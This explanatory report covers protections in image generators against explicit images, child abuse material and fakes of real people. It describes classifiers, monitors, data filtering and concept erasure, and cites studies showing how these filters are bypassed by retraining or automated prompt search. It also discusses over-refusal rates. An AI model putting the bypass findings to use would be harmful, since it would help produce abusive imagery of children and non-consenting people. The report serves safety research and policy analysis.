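# Safeguards in commercial image generators: built-in and added protections against explicit images and fakes of real people

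## How an image generator works and where safeguards can be placed

An image generator is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, other pictures, or both. Companies sell access to these programs through chat assistants, design software and programming interfaces that other firms build on. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models alone. Uses range from flyers and product photos to portraits of the user in 1980s clothes.

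An image generator that can make realistic portraits can also make realistic fakes. Without safeguards, it can produce sexual images of people who never agreed to them, false pictures of politicians, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or hold in most countries. OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and protections, that without safeguards the new model's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including sexual ones.

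A company can guard against misuse by removing pictures from the training data, altering the trained model, refusing requests, checking uploads and finished images, and acting against accounts afterwards. All of a product's protective layers together are usually called its safety stack. How much control the company has depends largely on who runs the model. A hosted model runs only on the company's own servers, so every request passes through the company's checks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it at home and alter it, and the company can't check what they request or generate.

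Regulators and child-protection groups generally prefer that companies build protections in from the start rather than add them later. Judging that preference requires knowing roughly what happens inside the model and around it.

### How a model learns to draw

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Software turns each caption into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the pictures it makes from a caption resemble training pictures with similar captions.

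Many generators, including Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's older DALL·E 3, are diffusion models. During training, the software adds a known amount of random noise to a picture, and a neural network estimates that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. The software then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the noise it added. After enough rounds, the network can distinguish picture from noise at every level, from faint grain to almost pure noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats, often for tens of steps. Each estimate depends on the prompt, so the noise gradually becomes a picture that fits the words.

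Some newer products build the generator into the chat model itself. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT wrote a text prompt and passed it to a separate program. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) instead describes a generator that sits "deep in the architecture" of the chat model and can use everything that model has learned. Such a generator typically produces a picture the way a language model produces text, as a long sequence of small pieces, each predicted from the conversation and the pieces so far. It can also transform a photo supplied by the user. This design can help safeguards, because a model that can interpret a conversation is better able to detect a bad request, but it also makes the model better at carrying out one that the user only hints at. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 does not describe its architecture, so it is unclear how closely that newer product follows the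 GPT-4o design.

Models of both types can draw things that no training picture showed. A model trained on pictures of otters in rivers and wigs in courtrooms can draw an otter in a judge's wig. The word "otter" appears in thousands of captions for pictures with different surroundings, and a network probably fits this data better if it encodes the look of an otter once and reuses it than if it handles every scene separately. It can then combine what it learned about otters and wigs when a prompt mentions both. Researchers call this compositional generalization, and when and how models manage it is still an open question.

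*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and others, warns that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary depictions of children. A developer could therefore delete every illegal image from the training data and still end up with a model that can produce new ones. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a progress report on the companies that had signed up to its principles, still called this "a real risk" and said more companies needed ways to deal with it.

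Fakes of real people are even easier to make, because the user can supply the face. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better than its predecessor at keeping the people in a reference photo recognisable. Removing every picture of a given politician from the training data would make it harder to generate that politician from a name, but it would do little to prevent edits of an uploaded photograph. Those edits rely on a general ability to keep a face recognisable, which customers pay for.

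### One request, step by step

Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a photo of two friends and asks for a version in which they stand on a beach at sunset. The system card for Images 2.5, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, gives a fairly detailed account of what happens next. (The company has since listed a card for Images 2.6 on its page *Deployment safety*.)

The chat side of the product handles the message first. OpenAI uses a language model to check whether the request breaks the rules, and if it does, the system refuses it without running the image model. A program that judges only the request is called a prompt classifier. The crudest check of this kind is a blocklist, a list of words or names that cause the system to refuse or rewrite a request. A blocklist is predictable and takes little compute, but it cannot distinguish a request for an anatomy diagram from one for pornography if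 both contain the same word.

A request that passes goes on to the image system, where a safety reasoning monitor examines it again. The monitor is a model that OpenAI trained to reason about the intent of a prompt and about written content policies. It checks the uploaded photo and the wording separately and also together, since a harmful edit may combine an innocent holiday photo with a short instruction that would be unremarkable next to a different picture. If the monitor finds a violation in any of the input, the system stops before generating an image.

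An ordinary classifier learns its rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule requires new labels and retraining. A reasoning monitor can instead read the rule when it makes each decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes two freely available OpenAI models that work this way on text. The developer supplies a written policy with each use and can rewrite it at any time, and the model gives its reasoning with its verdict. OpenAI first built the approach for internal use, but the system card does not identify the image monitor as one of these models.

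Uploads undergo additional checks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, separates tools for known material from tools for new material. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of the upload with the fingerprints of abuse images on lists that hotlines maintain, so it cannot detect a picture that nobody has catalogued. For new material, a company needs a classifier, which estimates from the content whether a picture is abusive and makes mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company uses both Thorn's classifier, Safer, and lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline.

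The model then generates the image, a step that has become more complex. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a thinking mode with Images 2.0. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the system can use this mode to reason about a prompt, search the web and return several images. The generator may therefore receive something quite different from what the user typed, which is one reason to check the input at the generator as well as at the chat window.

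An output classifier is a program that examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and the system withholds the picture if it breaks the rules. Because the classifier does not depend on the prompt's wording, it can detect an explicit image even when the prompt was evasive or entirely innocent. It cannot determine what the pixels do not show, such as whether the people pictured agreed to be depicted.

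If the beach picture passes, it reaches the user with C2PA metadata, a standard label recording where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Both help other people tell later that a picture came from a generator, but they don't prevent misuse.

Later still, OpenAI checks past activity, which it calls offline monitoring. The Images 2.5 card mentions suspending accounts only in connection with biological weapons risks, but OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes bans for illegal activity and a team that watches for banned people returning under new accounts. When a customer builds a product on OpenAI's models, one business account may represent thousands of people. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* advises such customers to send a stable, scrambled identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person without cutting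 off the whole business.

Almost every step in this sequence takes place outside the model. The only measure in the card that shapes the model itself comes much earlier, when OpenAI uses classifiers to keep harmful and explicit material out of the training data. For child abuse images, the company says it aims to stop the model from developing the capability at all. The later layers are there in case the model can still draw something it should not, and are meant to block the request or keep anyone from seeing the image.

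### Safety by design

The phrase "safety by design" predates the current generation of image models. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began work on it in 2018 with social media and other online services in mind. The regulator's *Principles Safety by Design* (2019) urged companies to consider user safety during development "rather than retrofitting safety considerations after users have experienced online harm". Its three principles covered the service provider's responsibility, users' autonomy, and transparency. The initiative's web page, *Safety by Design*, treats safety as something to plan for alongside privacy and security, and the regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, compares the initiative with the campaign to put seatbelts in every car. Britain later wrote the idea into law. Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) includes making internet services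 "safe by design" among the aims of the duties it places on them.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that works on responsible technology, applied the idea to generative AI in a 2024 paper written with staff from several companies, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Amazon's cloud division. Under their definition, which closely follows the Australian one, companies should consider how to minimise threats and harms throughout design, development and deployment, rather than retrofit safeguards after an issue has occurred. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that committed to the principles when Thorn (2024) announced them on 23 April, and eleven companies had committed by July. The paper is about child sexual abuse, but Thorn and All Tech Is Human invite readers to apply it to other harms, including non-consensual intimate images of adults.

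They divide a model's life into three stages.

- Develop covers the research and building of the model. Here the paper asks for responsible sourcing of training data, removal of abuse material, and repeated red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system break its rules.
- Deploy begins when the company puts the model into a product or otherwise makes it available. The measures include checks on inputs and outputs, a way for users to report bad results, and an assessment of the model before anyone gets access.
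- Maintain is the upkeep after that, as the model and its surroundings change. Companies should reassess models already on offer, keep old safeguards working with new releases, and remove models that someone built for abuse.

The third stage does not quite fit the definition. The paper opposes retrofitting, but it also recommends assessing models "retroactively" and repairing them. It seems to accept repair as part of a standing routine, but not waiting until somebody gets hurt to make a plan. That is sensible enough, but it means that the date a safeguard was added is not enough to tell whether it counts as safety by design.

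### Two questions in one phrase

People use "designed in" and "bolted on" to describe both when a company decided on a safeguard and whether the safeguard sits inside the model or around it. These are separate questions whose answers can come in any combination, and Thorn's paper gives an example of each.

| | Inside the model | Around the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Decided before launch** | Keep pictures of children out of a training set that includes adult sexual content | Build checks on prompts, uploads and finished images into the product |
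| **Decided after launch** | Withdraw a model already on offer, retrain it or edit its weights, then restore it | Add a rule to an existing filter so that it blocks a prompt known to have produced abusive images |

The top right cell causes most of the confusion. An output filter that a company plans before launch is safety by design in Thorn's sense, and it is the first measure on the paper's list for the deploy stage. Yet an engineer could fairly call it a bolted-on safeguard, because it leaves the model's abilities intact, and someone who got hold of the model without the filter could generate the images it had blocked. The bottom left cell covers the reverse case. Concept erasure, which edits the weights so that a model no longer draws a chosen thing, may come late and still change what the model can do.

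The claim that built-in protection works better may mean that safeguards work better when they are planned early, or that changing the model works better than filtering its inputs and outputs. Each claim needs its own evidence. If testers get past an output filter, for example, that is evidence against relying on filters, but it doesn't show whether the company should have planned the filter earlier.

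When a developer adds safeguards limits where it can put them. Cleaning the training data costs much less before training, because doing it afterwards means training the model again. The developer's other options after training are to edit the weights, though the edit may not last, or to add safeguards around the model, such as filters. A company that first considers misuse a week before launch will probably end up using filters, whether or not they are the best tool.

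Where a safeguard is placed matters most when the company gives up control of the model. Thorn and its co-authors recommend checking inputs and outputs only for closed models, since the checks require access to both. Their advice to separate children from adult content is meant for open models. If a developer finds that a model can produce abuse images but cannot practically retrain or edit it, they advise offering it only as a hosted service, so that filters still apply and nobody can download the weights. Protections inside the model also have drawbacks. Thorn and its co-authors acknowledge that cleaning the data too thoroughly could weaken a model at harmless tasks, and retraining is slow, whereas a company can add a filter rule within hours of discovering a problem.

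The main doubt about timing is whether companies can foresee misuse. In *Is safety by design ever feasible in an uncertain world*, Howell (2026) explains that under the Australian framework, platforms are meant to anticipate and eliminate harms before they occur. The question in the title is also a fair one for image generators, because a company cannot design against a misuse that nobody has thought of. It can still prepare for unexpected misuse by having working monitoring and a quick way to change the rules, which is roughly the purpose of the maintain stage.

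After the first year, Thorn concluded that safety by design is effective when companies carry it out rigorously. Its evidence was totals reported by the companies, such as hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of abusive models removed. These figures show that the companies acted, but not that early or internal measures worked better than the alternatives. Showing that would require the number of attempts that got through, or a comparison with companies that acted late.

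### Measuring a filter

Comparing safeguards well requires a few standard measures. For example, if 100 of 10,000 requests break the rules and the other 9,900 are harmless, a filter might stop 90 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 198 of the harmless ones.

The filter catches 90 percent of violating items (its recall) and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Even so, more than two thirds of the 288 requests it blocked were harmless. This happens whenever violations are rare, and the number of harmless images blocked grows with volume. At 3 billion images a week, if nearly all are harmless, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would block about 3 million harmless images.

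Over-refusal means blocking a request that the developer's own rules allow. If the rules allow all 9,900 harmless requests, the 198 that the filter wrongly blocks are over-refusals. If the chat model also declines 50 harmless requests that the filter would have passed, users would then experience 248 over-refusals. The filter's false-positive rate would stay the same because it covers only the filter's mistakes.

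Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting catches more violations but also blocks more innocent pictures. Thorn and its co-authors consider some trade-off of this kind unavoidable. They recommend human review of consequential decisions and an appeals process for people who think a decision was wrong.

Developers often publish the share of hostile test prompts that end with a forbidden image on the user's screen, which is easy to mistake for the output filter's failure rate. Suppose testers try 100 such prompts, the model draws something harmless for 60 of them, and the filter catches 36 of the other 40 images. Only 4 percent of the prompts succeeded, but the filter missed 10 percent of the forbidden images. If the next version of the model followed instructions more faithfully and drew a forbidden image for all 100 prompts, the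 same filter, still catching 90 percent, would let 10 through.

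## Filtering the training data

Data filtering, the earliest safeguard a developer can apply, removes chosen kinds of images before training. Its effect is part of the model's weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model. Its protection depends on how many unwanted images the filter misses and on what the model can produce by combining what it learned from the remaining images.

### Sorting hundreds of millions of pictures

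Modern training sets are too large to check by hand, so developers train a classifier to do it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed graphic violence and sexual content from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator.

OpenAI staff first specified what they were looking for and gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category. A classifier trained on so few pictures makes many mistakes, and OpenAI used those mistakes to decide which pictures people should label next. To reduce false alarms, it set the classifier to flag pictures very freely and had people label the flagged ones, which were mostly harmless. Because this doesn't reveal what a classifier misses, OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violating pictures they tended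 to miss, and searched the whole collection for similar ones for people to label.

The finished filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule. OpenAI accepted this loss because it could train the model on more pictures later, whereas removing something a model has already learned is much harder. To test the filters, it trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, though OpenAI gives no figures.

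### Fewer pictures of women

The two GLIDE models also differed, unintentionally, in how often they depicted women. When OpenAI prompted them for pictures of a chief executive, the unfiltered model produced mostly men and the filtered one almost exclusively men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent, but of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that pictures of women in the data were more often sexualised, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

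To correct this, it gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A second classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered rather than the filtered data. If the estimate was 0.8, pictures of that kind were four times as common in the unfiltered data (0.8 divided by 0.2), so the picture counted four times. The second classifier had to be fairly crude, since a precise one might have learned to reproduce the filter. With the new weights, the change in the frequency of both words shrank to about 1 percent.

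For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who were overrepresented among the sexual images that the filters caught. An early version of the model could still produce nudity and sexual content. It is unclear how much of that ability came from the looser filters, but OpenAI addressed it largely with refusals, blocklists and classifiers around the model rather than stricter filtering.

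### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI faced a similar choice with Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model from late 2022. It used a detector from LAION, the organisation that compiled the training data. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to Microsoft's catalogue page for version 2.1, the cut-off was a conservative 0.1. At that setting, the filter discards many pictures that the detector rates as probably harmless.

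The cut-off probably dates from version 2.0, because Stability AI relaxed the filter within weeks, in version 2.1. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the original setting had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to generate people. Some users objected to any filtering. Artnet News quoted a Reddit user who expected the community to have a good model "once we add back what we want".

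Even the strict filter did not remove the ability to draw nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 prompts from a standard test of inappropriate content through several versions and used an automatic detector to find exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with nudity, and version 2.0 still produced some. Two later studies compared versions 1.4 and 2.1. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, found that detections fell from 743 to 586, or 21 percent, while *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports a fall from 376 to 197, or 48 percent.

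These totals are at best a rough guide to the effect of filtering. The count in *MACE* includes armpits, bellies and feet, which a pornography filter is not meant to remove. Detections of genitals and female breasts alone fell from 291 to 188, or 35 percent. Both later comparisons also used the version with the loosened filter. Stability AI had also changed the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, so it is hard to say how much of any difference came from filtering.

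### The same model on cleaner and dirtier data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training one model design on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. Each model then generated 10,000 images, nine tenths of them from prompts for unsafe content, and automatic classifiers checked the results. The table shows the four models trained on about eight million images each.

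| Unsafe share of training images | All unsafe outputs | Nudity | Other sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.2% (original data) | 20.6% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

Cutting the share of unsafe training images from 1.2 percent to zero reduced unsafe outputs by four percentage points, while cutting it from 9.6 to 5 percent reduced them by less than one. Removing only half the unsafe images from a bad dataset therefore helps little. Filtering also worked better for nudity than for most other categories. The model trained on the cleanest data produced about 40 percent less nudity than the model trained on the original data. Hate and self-harm in the outputs showed no clear relationship with the training data. With harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe images about 1 percent of the time, which is roughly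 the classifier's error rate.

The rate of unsafe output was still 16.6 percent when the training data contained no images that the filter had labeled unsafe. The filter may have missed some, so the researchers trained another model only on pictures that four different classifiers all labeled safe. Its rate was still 13.6 percent. The original training pictures had come from other image generators, so the researchers also tried real photographs, and the rate rose to 23.1 percent. They think that the model composes unsafe scenes from harmless parts, much as generators can combine objects they have never seen together.

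Later training undid much of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues trained the models further on about 3,000 safe, attractive pictures, as developers often do to improve a generator's style. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, and the rate for the model trained on the original data rose to 26.6 percent, which narrowed the gap from 4 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers suspect that the extra training made both models more capable and realistic, including when they draw unsafe things.

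The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The cleanest model's unsafe rate ranged from 9 to 19 percent depending on the classifier, and repeated training runs gave averages between 14.5 and 19.3 percent. The first author works at Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators and supplied some of the computing.

### Why removing illegal images is not enough

The compilers of LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, removed known CSAM by matching fingerprints and keywords. As Thorn warned, a model can still combine children with adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) divide the American legal definition into two elements, sexually explicit conduct and the involvement of someone under 18.

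A developer therefore has to remove at least one of the two categories, images of children or adult sexual content. OpenAI researchers trained a version of GLIDE without any pictures of people. They could not get it to generate people, but few customers would want such a model. Removing sexual content requires deciding what counts as sexual, which even experts find difficult. Creţu and colleagues instead filtered out images of people under 18, a clearer category. This also let them test Thorn's advice to keep images of children separate from adult sexual content.

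The researchers first tested more than 20 methods for detecting children in images. They used 10,000 pictures from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of images with human faces. People had labelled these pictures by hand, and paintings, digital art and pictures showing only part of a child's body also counted as images of children. Some methods estimated ages from faces or bodies, some analysed the captions, and others asked a model that can interpret pictures whether a child was present.

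The best method found 93.9 percent of the pictures with children in CC3M. It combined a model that used both the picture and its caption with a list of 556 words, and flagged a picture if either indicated a child. The list also matched words inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration", and the method wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. Searching captions alone was much less useful. The words "child" and "children" found only about one in ten of the pictures with children.

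A filter with 94 percent recall would still miss millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. The researchers estimate that checking LAION's two billion English-captioned pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though some methods can run on many machines at once. In their own experiments, they filtered CC3M and LAION-Face using the method with 93.9 percent recall, but it found only 87.3 percent of the pictures with children in LAION-Face. It removed more than a quarter of each collection and still left about 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

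### How many tries it takes

Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, keeping everything else the same. They could not legally or ethically test for abuse images, so they asked the generators for a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. They recruited 1,135 raters to judge whether the pictures showed both the child and the glasses.

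Their measure of difficulty is the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability r, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1-r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1-(1-r)^n.

If each try succeeds with probability r = 0.2, ten tries give an 89 percent chance of at least one success, and 14 tries raise it above 95 percent. With r = 0.02, ten tries give an 18 percent chance, and it takes 149 to pass 95 percent. When r is small, the number of tries needed to reach 95 percent is about 3/r, so if a filter makes success ten times rarer, a user needs about ten times as many tries. On a home computer that makes a picture every five seconds, 149 tries take about 12 minutes. On a hosted service, each try also gives the company another chance to block the request or notice the account.

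The formula assumes that each try has the same chance of producing an unsafe image, which is reasonable if the user picks prompts at random, but prompts differ a great deal. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each through their cleanest model, 57 percent of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40 percent did so sometimes, and 2 percent did so every time. A user who notices which prompts work will need fewer tries than the formula predicts, while one who keeps repeating a prompt that doesn't work may never succeed.

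Creţu and colleagues suggest judging whether a model is secure by adding the time needed to alter it to the time needed for all the tries. They say the total should exceed some long period, such as 20 years. For a hosted model, this mostly means that the number of tries must be very large. Altering an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new one.

The filtered models fell far short of this standard. With the CC3M model, at most 12 prompts gave a 95 percent chance of producing an image of a child wearing glasses, which implies a success rate of 22 to 24 percent per prompt. The model trained on the larger LAION-Face collection needed nine prompts. Automating the search for effective prompts reduced these numbers to nine and seven, respectively.

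Filtering did make the children look older. Raters put their average age at about 15, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. Perhaps the filter missed teenagers more often than small children, or perhaps the model relied more on its training images of adults. The change matters because some American states punish material showing younger children more severely, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

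Further training on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection. The CC3M model then took only one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model took no more. This supports the Reddit user's prediction that people could easily add back what Stability AI had removed, although the children in the generated images still looked about three years older.

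Better detection would not have prevented this. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character introduced after the model was trained. Prompting alone never produced the character. After they trained the model further on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models applies to people willing to retrain them. Filtering still modestly hinders people who only type prompts, as the earlier tests showed.

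### What glasses can stand in for

The experiment found that a model can still draw children after the best available filter has removed most of them from its training data. This finding transfers to the real harm better than the claim that a filtered model could just as easily combine a child with sexual conduct, because that claim depends on using glasses as a stand-in for sexual conduct.

The real combination could be harder for a model to produce than the stand-in, children wearing glasses. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while sexual images usually involve whole bodies and poses, which the experiment barely covered. The children that the filter missed may have included some with glasses, so the model may have had direct examples to copy. A developer who had removed all illegal material would leave no such examples of the real combination. Commercial developers often filter explicit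 images too, which makes both parts of the combination rarer, but Creţu and colleagues tested removing only one. They acknowledge that they cannot legally check whether the stand-in behaves like the real combination.

Other differences may make the experiment understate the risk from commercial models. The researchers' models were small by industry standards. They expect a larger dataset to make the task easier, because more images of children would get past the same filter and the model would generalise better. The difference between their two collections is consistent with that. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on child filtering alone, but its figure of 12 prompts is not an estimate for abuse images from a commercial product.

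An imperfect filter might still be enough to make prompting alone fail. In *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues estimated that models begin to imitate a particular face or art style after roughly 200 to 600 training images. If a similar number applied to children in general, a filter for LAION-Face could miss no more than about 600 of some four million pictures of children, a recall of 99.985 percent. A broad category may well behave differently from one person's face, but the calculation suggests that a recall of 94 percent is far too low.

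### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues therefore tested how well their models could generate playgrounds, mothers and women. The LAION-Face model became much worse at generating playgrounds, probably because every picture in that collection contains a face and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. The CC3M model, whose collection includes many pictures without people, showed no significant loss.

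Filtering did not make women harder to generate, and on CC3M it made mothers easier to generate, perhaps because fewer children appeared with them. After filtering, mothers looked about 9 to 12 years older, and on LAION-Face both mothers and women more often appeared as paintings or other stylised images. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

One test used a filter with fewer false positives to see whether the earlier filter's mistakes had caused the side effects. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised. But on CC3M, the new filter led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. The side effects seem to come partly from removing children from the data, not only from filtering mistakes, and they are hard to predict.

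Standard quality scores barely reflected any of this. Creţu and colleagues found few significant changes in a measure that compares generated images with real ones across many subjects. Friedrich and colleagues used similar overall measures and found no measurable loss of quality from filtering. A model can score as well as before even if it has lost the ability to depict playgrounds, so a developer has to test the subjects that a filter is likely to affect.

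### Licensed pictures and famous faces

Filtering a famous person out of the training data is easier than filtering out children, because a named individual appears in far fewer pictures and captions often give the name. If Verma and colleagues are right about the threshold, a model trained on fewer than about 200 pictures of a film star probably cannot draw a recognisable likeness from the name alone. Creţu and colleagues saw a small example of this in their own models, which could not draw three child actors who became famous after the training data was collected.

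A developer can try to achieve the same thing by choosing its pictures instead of scraping the web. Getty Images and Adobe sell generators trained largely on licensed pictures. Agencies also license photographs of celebrities, so to keep famous faces out, the developer must exclude those photographs or keep their number low. When such a generator does not produce a likeness of a film star, an outsider cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a blocklist caught the name. Finding out would require testing the model with the filters switched off or counting the star's pictures in the training data.

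Even if filtering left a model unable to depict a particular person, it would not stop users from editing uploaded photographs of them, and anyone who can retrain a model can teach it a new face. Microsoft's page for Stable Diffusion 2.1 presents this kind of personalisation, which uses a handful of pictures of one subject, as an ordinary feature.

A generator trained without images of famous people also cannot illustrate a news story about a president or draw a caricature of one. Training on fewer images does not necessarily lower general quality. Friedrich and colleagues got similar scores from one million training images as from eight million, and saw a clear loss of variety only at 100,000. Missing subjects are more likely to be the problem. Stability AI's customers quickly noticed such gaps, and when the company loosened its filter for version 2.1, it advertised the return of "people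 and pop culture".

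## Changing what a trained model will draw

After a model is trained, a developer can still edit its weights, steer each image as the model generates it, or train the system to answer a forbidden request with an allowed image. All three methods are meant to make the model draw something else, so that no forbidden image has to be withheld.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure edits a trained model's weights to remove something like nudity or a named person, which takes much less computing than training a new model. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. In 2023, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, a method that alters a finished model in 1,000 small training steps and needs no new pictures. Researchers still use it as a baseline.

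The method depends on how a diffusion model follows a prompt. The model can estimate the noise in an unfinished picture with the prompt or without it, and the difference between the two estimates gives the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Ordinary generation exaggerates this difference so that the picture fits the words more closely, a technique called classifier-free guidance. Erasure trains the model to go the other way:

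ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

- x is the unfinished picture, and t is the step it has reached, which determines how much noise remains.
- c is the concept to erase, written as a word or short phrase.
- ε_old is the original model's estimate of the noise. It appears both with the concept as a prompt and without any prompt.
- ε_new is the estimate from the copy under repair.
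- η (eta) sets how hard to push away from the concept.
- The arrow means that training adjusts the copy until its estimate matches the right-hand side.

Each estimate consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.3 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". The word adds 0.2, so with η = 1 the training target is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With η = 3 it is −0.3.

To erase nudity, a developer makes two copies of the model and freezes one. The editable copy starts a picture from noise with the prompt "nudity" and stops partway. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that unfinished picture with and without the word, and the software uses these estimates in the formula to calculate a target. The software then changes the editable copy's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between that copy's own estimate and the target. After 1,000 rounds, the word steers pictures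 away from nudity instead of towards it. The developer doesn't have to collect explicit images, because the model generates its own training examples.

The developer also has to choose which weights to edit. Cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to the picture. Editing only these layers suits removing a named artist's style, because other artists' styles stay mostly intact. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so to remove it the researchers edited the other layers, which shape the picture whatever the prompt says. On the standard test of inappropriate content, the edited model produced 134 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from the strictly filtered version 2.0.

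Erasing one kind of object also makes a model worse at drawing others. The researchers removed ten kinds of object, each from a separate copy of the model. On average, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 percent of pictures, down from 78.2 percent, but recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. French horns disappeared almost completely, but removing them caused one of the largest drops in recognition of the other objects. Churches mostly survived, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building.

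A company that wanted to erase real people from a model would have to handle many names, probably as complaints arrived. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor, with little harm to other people's likenesses. Erasing people one after another is harder, since each edit can disturb the results of earlier ones. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), a model that had gone through 100 successive edits drew a substitute figure when a prompt named an erased person. The recognition rate was 3.5 percent for erased celebrities and 65.9 percent for those the researchers meant to keep. Without the paper's two techniques for limiting interference, these rates fell to 0.3 percent and 54.4 percent, so erasure was more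 thorough but did more harm to the other likenesses. Neither result covers edits to uploaded photographs.

### Steering while the picture forms

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, left the weights alone and changed the calculation at each step of generation. Their method uses the same differences between noise estimates as erasure does:

ε_final = ε(z) + s [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

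γ = μ [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

In these equations, z is the unfinished picture, p is the user's prompt, and s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The text u is a fixed list of things to avoid, including nudity, violence and self-harm. At each step the model estimates the noise three times: without text, with the user's prompt, and with the list. The correction γ subtracts the direction towards the listed things. If γ were zero, the first line would be ordinary classifier-free guidance.

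The factor μ determines where the correction applies, and the software calculates it separately for every number in the estimate. It is zero wherever the estimate for the user's prompt exceeds the estimate for the unsafe list by at least a chosen threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the distance between the two, up to a cap of 1. A higher threshold corrects more of the picture. (The printed formula uses a maximum, but the cap it describes requires a minimum.)

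Correcting from the first step can change the whole composition, so the software can delay the correction until the rough layout has formed. It can also use momentum, which strengthens a correction that keeps pointing the same way from step to step. The weakest of the four recommended settings starts correcting after 15 of about 50 steps, and the strongest starts immediately. With a prompt that would otherwise produce a nude, the medium setting tends to add a bikini, and stronger ones add something more like a dress.

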